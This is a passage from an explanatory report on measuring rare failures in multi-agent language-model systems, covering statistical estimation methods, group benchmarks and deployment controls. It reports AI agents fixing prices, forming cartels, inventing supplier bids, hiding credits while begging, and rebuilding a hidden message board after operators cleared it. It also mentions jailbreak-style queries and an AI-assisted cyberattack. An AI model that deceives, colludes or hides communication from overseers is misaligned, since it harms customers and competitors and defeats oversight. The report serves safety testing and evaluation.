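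The twofold gain is modest and comes from 40 repetitions of one story opening. The reference probability for that opening, 1 in 80,000, is based on only about 13 toxic stories in a million. Still, as in the ocean study, the most obvious measure of progress was a poor one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies splitting to a model's activations instead of its text and reports fewer estimates of zero.

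Liu and colleagues also point out that splitting, unlike importance sampling, draws its samples from the original model, so a tester who later broadens the definition of the failure can reuse them. For another story opening, they lowered the toxicity threshold after the runs. Their best estimates for the broader event were within about 2% of the reference, while two methods aimed at the original event gave estimates about 60% too low.

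### Forecasting from the most failure-prone tests

Splitting and importance sampling measure how often one setup fails. An operator has many setups, and most of the risk may come from the worst few, which a small test is likely to miss. Jones and colleagues try to forecast how bad the worst setups will be. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A hundred queries may all get safe answers and still differ widely in their probability of getting an unsafe one.

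Let p be the probability for the worst query among n. A branch of statistics called extreme-value theory suggests that, for many kinds of data, the largest values in a sample grow in a regular way as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume that

−ln p = c·n^(−k),

and find c and k from the ten highest probabilities in the test set. Suppose that −ln p is 12 for the worst of 100 queries and 9 for the worst of 1,000. It then falls by a quarter with every tenfold increase in n, and the forecast runs as follows:

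| Number of queries | −ln p | Probability for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 10,000 | 6.75 | 1 in 850 |
| 100,000 | 5.06 | 1 in 160 |

They tested this on queries that tried to get Claude models from 2024 to give instructions for making dangerous substances. When they forecast the risk among 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries instead of a trend to the top ten. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence.

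The average error over that wider range was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% outside a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A forecast from ten data points can evidently be far off when the sample misses the kind of query that matters. The method also relies on later queries being of the same kind as the tested ones, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users or attackers change their approach.

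The forecast assumes that the trend among tested setups continues among untested ones, but in groups of agents a phase transition can break that trend. In the majority-copying example, a group on its preferred side switches when there are about 28 stubborn agents for every 100 ordinary ones. Suppose that none of the 900 tested groups has more than 15 stubborn agents per 100 ordinary ones, but a few deployed groups have more than 28. If the groups are large, a switch is very unlikely in every test and almost certain in those few deployed groups. The jump may be hard to predict from the ten worst tests.

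Trends in group size can fail in the same way, as with the Llama groups whose preferred word reversed once they were large enough.

### Finding a failure and measuring its frequency

Much safety testing aims to find failures rather than measure how often they happen. In red teaming, people or programs search for an input that makes a system misbehave. One success proves that the failure is possible, but Yang and colleagues note that it does not show how often the failure happens. The same limitation applies to the self-spreading messages that Papadopoulos and colleagues bred. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss common ones if it looks in the wrong place or gets stuck. A search that finds nothing also gives no upper limit on the failure rate. The rule of three gives an upper limit only because its runs are a random sample of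 what will be deployed.

Testers need to find the failures an attacker could trigger and measure the frequency of those that happen without an attacker. An attacker who can choose what the agents read will choose the worst input, however rare it is in ordinary use. If a group can drift into a bad state by chance, the frequency determines whether an operator of 100,000 groups should expect ten failures or none. A search can also help with measurement by supplying examples of the harmful behaviour, which Yang and colleagues say the method that shifts a model's activations needs to build its proposal.

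### From one model to a group

Nobody seems to have published work that applies importance sampling or splitting to a group of language models. The nearest precedent is work on epidemics, which follow similar mathematics to behaviours that spread from agent to agent. *On Computer-Intensive Simulation and Estimation Methods for Rare Event Analysis* (2013) uses splitting to estimate the chance that an outbreak grows past a given size, without changing the simulation program.

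Splitting looks better suited to live agents than importance sampling. The tester only needs to save a group's state, copy it and continue the run from each copy. A language-model agent's state is largely text, so an outside tester could often do this without access to the model's internals. The copy has to include everything the agents have changed, such as files and databases. Importance sampling requires the probability of every choice under both the original and the altered system, and many companies do not reveal these probabilities.

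Copying a group of agents is useful only if the copies can turn out differently, and the recent models that Wang tested showed almost no randomness. A hundred copies of a group built from those models would behave the same way unless something else varied, such as the order in which the agents act.

Large numbers of choices are a particular problem for importance sampling, because each weight is a product with one factor for every choice. Ordinary sampling and splitting do not have to account for each choice separately. A naming game with 24 agents and 15 rounds has 720 choices between two words, and so more than 10²¹⁶ possible histories. Suppose a proposal shifts the odds of choices that do not affect the failure from 50–50 to 55–45. A thousand weighted runs then give about as much precision as 600 unweighted ones after 50 such choices, and as about seven after 500. A failure that can begin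 with any agent makes importance sampling harder still, as events with words in any order did for GPT-2.

The hard part of splitting is again measuring progress. This is easiest for majority-copying agents with no memory, because the number of votes on each side completely describes the group's state. A group of 1,000 with a majority force of 1.2 takes 700 billion rounds on average to change sides, so its chance of doing so in a 100-round run is about 1 in 7 billion. Splitting could estimate this chance using ten stages, each with a probability of about 0.1 and 9,000 runs. Simulating these runs with the measured response formula in place of the model would take little computation. With live agents at the earlier price, a full run would cost $510 and the whole estimate up to $46 million.

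In other groups, counting the affected agents leaves out too much. In the earlier example of a network with hubs, a behaviour that starts with a hub is nearly five times as likely to cause a large outbreak as one that starts with an ordinary agent. A tester who measures progress by that count would treat the two starts as equal. If the tester then copied mostly ordinary starts, the estimates would usually be too low and occasionally much too high. Progress is even harder to measure when agents remember weeks of work, because two groups with the same votes may have very different plans in their notes.

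A tester could adapt the method that worked for the ocean model by first making the failure common, either by adding stubborn agents or by raising the sampling temperature, and recording the states that groups pass through before they fail. The tester could then return to normal conditions in steps, refining the measure of progress towards failure at each step. This assumes that groups fail by the same route under normal conditions as under exaggerated ones. In the ocean model, the route changed only moderately as the noise fell, but a group that crosses a transition between the two settings might fail in an entirely different way.

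All of these methods also require the tester to define the failure before starting. Splitting allows some revision afterwards, but its extra runs will still have been chosen using the first definition. Ordinary repeated runs might happen to produce a collective state that nobody has thought of, but these methods direct no extra runs towards it.

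## How groups of agents are tested today and what the tests leave out

Most tests that developers publish involve only one agent, so they are far from measuring rare failures in groups. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card describing how it tested the model and what it found. Anderson wrote in August 2026 that these cards contained almost no group tests. The exceptions were Vending-Bench Arena, in which models run competing vending-machine businesses, and some basic tests of group capabilities in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

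Anderson's claim is nearly right. An older Anthropic card, for Claude Opus 4.5, also has a section on multi-agent search, in which one model directs several others. That test also measures how well a team does its job, not how it might go wrong. The claim covers only cards published by late August 2026, so it does not apply to newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers also publish some group tests elsewhere, as Anthropic did with its experiments on job queues and price-fixing.

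Vending-Bench Arena does reveal misconduct. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices when it competed against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

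The benchmark scores a model by the money it makes, so successful misconduct can raise the score. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes how Opus 5 set a record while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds. It notes that a simulation does not prove the model would do the same in a real business.

### Fifteen ways for a group to fail

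The broadest set of group tests comes from academic researchers. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built small simulations of fifteen possible failures, using models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows some of their results.

| Setting | What counted as a failure | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Three sellers with basic instructions | Prices rose or stayed high | 1 of 5 |
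| Three sellers told to value long-term returns | Prices rose or stayed high | 0 of 5 |
| Three sellers also given a patient, reward-seeking persona | Prices rose or stayed high | 3 of 5 |
| Ten agents and a summariser judging a false news story | The summariser called it true | 6 of 10 |
| Five agents planning a medical treatment | The final plan followed a biased clinician | 0 of 10 |
| The same five, with the clinician described as highly experienced | The final plan followed a biased clinician | 10 of 10 |
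| Two agents trying to pass a secret number through a filter | The receiver worked out the number | 0 of 10 |

The sellers had identical goods and costs, and the seller with the lowest price won each sale. Their prompts did not mention collusion, but the sellers could message one another, and in some runs they openly agreed to form a cartel. Huang and colleagues suggest that collusion depends on an agent's capabilities, strategy and persona. Their comparison varied only the instructions, and five runs per version are too few to establish even the effect of those. If the second and third versions had the same true failure rate, a difference of three failures would appear by chance about one time in six.

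The medical result is much stronger. One agent followed the clinical guidelines and another, playing a senior clinician, recommended the wrong treatment. The last two agents, an auditor and a summariser, rejected the wrong plan in every run until their prompts described the clinician as highly experienced. They then accepted it in every run, although the same prompts warned that authorities can be wrong. A tester could probably find this failure without a group test, by giving the auditor the earlier messages with and without the description and comparing its answers.

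Following the majority could help or hurt. In another experiment, a moderator chose between two fixes for a faulty phone after hearing from ten agents. When the moderator began with the right answer and seven agents supported the wrong one, it switched to the wrong one in all four runs. When it began with the wrong answer and seven agents supported the right one, it switched to the right one in three of four runs.

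Huang and colleagues describe such failures as frequent. They were frequent in several of the simulations, but the researchers designed the simulations to give each failure an opportunity to occur, so the rates don't estimate how often deployed systems fail. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) adds that a catalogue of failures cannot establish which interaction rules, information or mix of agents produces them. Changing one line of a prompt and comparing the results, as in the medical test, is a better way to find out.

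### Ten agents for fifteen days

Those simulations ended after a few rounds, but *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns that the company Emergence AI ran for fifteen days. Each town started with ten agents. The agents had more than 120 tools, kept diaries and long-term memories, needed energy to survive and could vote on laws that changed the town. All five towns had the same rules, including bans on theft, violence and arson. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

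| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 12 |

The paper counts successful punches, thefts and acts of arson as crimes, although Gizmodo remarked that the experiment did not seem to define a crime. The totals for the Gemini, Grok and GPT-5-mini towns come from an Emergence AI graph, as described by alphai.cz (2026). The mixed town's total is 352 in that graph, but the paper's counts for individual agents add up to 237, perhaps because of a different run or way of counting.

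According to alphai.cz, crime in the Grok town was low for two days and rose sharply on the third, and the town had collapsed by the fourth. A two-day test would not have shown the collapse.

How well a town appeared to do also depended on the measure. The GPT-5-mini town had almost no crime, but every agent in it died. They must have run out of energy, because the only other way to die was by a vote, and they cast none. The Claude town had no crime but the most confirmed lies, nearly all from agents that begged for credits while hiding the ones they had. Its agents also voted in favour of proposals 98% of the time. Akkil and colleagues call this town's government stable and deliberative, but on their own scale, approval above 85% suggests rubber-stamping.

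They report one run per town and say that several others with the same setup ended in broadly the same way. This makes it plausible that the choice of model caused the largest differences, but it does not make any outcome certain. Even if five runs match, a different outcome could still occur in up to 45% of runs. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 matching runs, or twelve years if a tester ran them one after another.

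The evidence that the agents influenced one another's conduct is weaker. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues attribute the difference to a law-abiding majority in the mixed town, but elsewhere they describe the same town as having a "high-violation majority". Two of the town's three Gemini agents committed 216 of its 237 crimes, and the third committed three. The two Claude agents took 8,168 actions in total; one committed three crimes and the other none. With only one reported run, nobody can separate the influence of neighbours from chance events in that town.

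Akkil and colleagues also conclude that the towns fell into a few distinct attractors. All five towns started in the same state, so the experiment could not show which other starting states would lead to the same outcomes. They acknowledge that they used cheaper models and did not vary the number of agents, and they make no statistical claims about which model is better.

### What changes between a test and a deployment

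*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways to judge whether a group test is valid. It was written for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. A test has construct validity if it measures what the tester cares about. The crime count in the GPT-5-mini town lacked it. A test has external validity if its results hold in other settings. For groups of agents, this depends on whether differences between the test and the deployment move a control parameter past a threshold.

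**The mix of models** changes how strongly agents imitate each other on average. In the majority-copying model, a mixed group moves away from an even split when its members' average majority force, β, exceeds 1. A company might test its own agents, with β = 0.5, and find that they never form a majority. If customers then connect agents with β = 2, the combined group will form a majority once the customers' agents make up more than a third of it. Models can also differ in how they respond to incentives. In a simulated warehouse where idle agents lost points, Huang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash took over another agent's job in nine runs out of ten and GPT-4o mini in none.

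The length of an agent's memory determines how many past events influence each of its choices. A smaller committed minority can overturn a convention when memories are short, so a test with short memories could make a harmful convention look easier to dislodge than it would be in use. Long memories can also preserve mistakes. In the mixed town, the official record included the creation of a new agent, but no such agent appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing for its arrival and published a letter of welcome.

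Many control parameters change during a run, such as an agent's remaining energy or the length of its notes, though duration is not itself a control parameter. A longer run also gives rare fluctuations more chances to move the group into another regime.

**The network** sets how many others an agent can influence. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company whose personnel agents start working directly with its IT and finance agents. Suppose an agent with a bad habit spreads it to an average of 0.7 other agents in its own department. Each department passes its own test because the habit dies out. If new links between departments let the agent spread the habit to an average of 0.4 more agents elsewhere, then R, the average number of agents it spreads the habit to, rises to 1.1. The habit can now spread through the company, although no agent has changed.

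**Real users** decide what the group starts with and supply outside influences, which the formulas represent by the field h. A news story or a popular request can push every agent in the same direction at once. Anderson points out that agents sharing a code repository could all go wrong together because of something they read there.

Users can also assemble groups of agents that the developer never tested. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude to split a cyberattack into harmless-looking tasks and then passed them to other Claude agents. Testing one agent on one of those tasks would have revealed few problems.

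**Later updates** can change every agent's behaviour at once. Anderson reports that Claude models began lying and forming cartels in Vending-Bench Arena after Anthropic trained them in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents. Anderson says the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports a smaller improvement, with the deception gone but the model still forming some cartels. Fable 5, released less than two weeks after that post, formed more cartels than Opus 4.8.

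An operator who upgraded would have needed to repeat the test. Reid and colleagues say that small changes also require retesting, because an agent with a reworded prompt or a new tool is in effect a different agent.

### Growing in stages

No single test covers all these differences, so Reid and colleagues recommend four stages, each exposing the system to more real conditions than the last.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
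|---|---|---|
| Simulation with simplified tasks | How the group responds to different sizes, prompts and starting states | Whether the simulated world resembles the real one |
| Isolated test with realistic tools and limits | Faults in permissions, message formats and handovers | Real users and outside events |
| Small pilot under close supervision | Real requests and unexpected uses | Full size, long duration and light supervision |
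| Full deployment with monitoring | How the group behaves under the conditions that matter | Nothing in principle, but failures now cause real harm |

Simulation is the only stage where testers can easily test a wide range of group sizes and deliberately cause disasters. If results from a later stage contradict the simulation, Reid and colleagues advise finding out why before going further.

They also suggest multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor to allow for the simulation's flaws. This is reasonable when the real system fails in the same way as the simulated one, only more often. A rate of zero stays at zero whatever the factor, so a tester who sees no failures should instead multiply the upper limit from the rule of three. The method also fails at a transition, because multiplying the zero chance of a large outbreak below R = 1 cannot give the positive chance above it.

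Reid and colleagues warn that close supervision of a pilot may hide coordination problems that emerge once the supervision is relaxed. Suppose an undesirable behaviour has an R of 1.6, but the pilot's supervisors block half of all transmissions. R is then 0.8, and each incident dies out after affecting an average of five agents. If the company later removes the supervisors, R returns to 1.6, and a single affected agent has a 64% chance of starting a large outbreak.

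Adding agents can push a group past a threshold even when supervision stays the same. If any two agents are equally likely to meet, R grows in proportion to the size of the group. Consider a pilot with 1,000 agents in which each incident affects two agents on average, including the first. R is then 0.5, meaning that each affected agent spreads the problem directly to half an agent on average, so doubling the group would bring R to the threshold of 1. Growing by a quarter at a time would raise the average incident to 2.7 agents and then to 4.6, giving the operator a chance to notice and stop. But the operator would have to wait for roughly fifty incidents at each size to distinguish an average of 2 from one of 4.6 with reasonable confidence. The other warning signs that precede some transitions take similarly patient observation to detect.

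Shrinking the group again may not undo the damage. If the larger group has settled on a harmful convention, the remaining agents may keep it, as groups did after researchers removed a stubborn minority. A plan to reverse an expansion therefore has to include restoring the agents' memories and shared files from an earlier copy.

### Limits on size and automatic halts

An operator can also limit the harm from failures that testing misses, for example by dividing a large deployment into small groups that cannot communicate with each other. In the earlier example where R grew with group size, splitting 1,000 agents into twenty groups of 50 would lower R from about 5 to about 0.25, and no outbreak could reach more than 50 agents.

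Limiting group size prevents agents in different groups from sharing work or discoveries, and small groups are also worse at holding a good decision. With a majority force of 1.2, one of the twenty groups would change sides every five rounds on average, whereas a single group of 1,000 would almost never do so. Size limits therefore suit systems in which the main danger is contagion, but they can harm systems that rely on a stable agreement. They also don't stop copies of one model from making the same mistake in all twenty groups.

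The separation has to work in practice. Anderson reports that in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI unknowingly cleared the agents' hidden message board, and the agents eventually rebuilt it. An instruction in a prompt works only as long as the agent follows it. Akkil and colleagues recommend enforcing limits in the software that carries out an agent's actions, so that it blocks forbidden actions whatever the agent decides.

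Automatic halts stop a group when some measurement passes a limit. How much harm they prevent depends on how fast they act. Suppose an alarm sounds when ten agents have just adopted a bad behaviour, each adopter passes it on within a minute, and stopping the group takes five minutes. In a large group, about 100 agents will have adopted the behaviour by the time the group stops if each adopter passes it to an average of 1.2 others (R = 1.2), and about 630 if the average is 2 (R = 2).

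A more sensitive alarm acts sooner but interrupts more healthy groups. An operator who checks 1,000 groups every hour, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check, will halt about 24 groups a day for no reason. Each halt can leave work half done, for instance with a new employee on the payroll but unable to log in. An alarm also catches only failures that affect what it measures. A limit on crime would have stopped the Grok town but not the GPT-5-mini town, where the agents died without committing enough crime to reach the limit.

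Pausing a group of agents may not fix anything by itself. The 2010 trading pause may have worked because buyers had time to return, but a group of agents with no one outside it to step in will resume with the same memories and in the same regime. Restoring an earlier copy of the agents avoids this but discards all the work done since. If every agent then restarts at once, their requests may overload the resources they share, so the operator should restart them a few at a time.

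Halts also require someone with the authority to order them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes three kinds of deployment by who governs the agents. When one organisation runs every agent, it can limit or stop the whole group. When several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, none can limit or stop the whole group alone, so they need to agree in advance who may call a halt and on what evidence. On the open internet, no authority governs all the agents. A company can withdraw its own agents, but doing so suddenly may disrupt others that depend on them.
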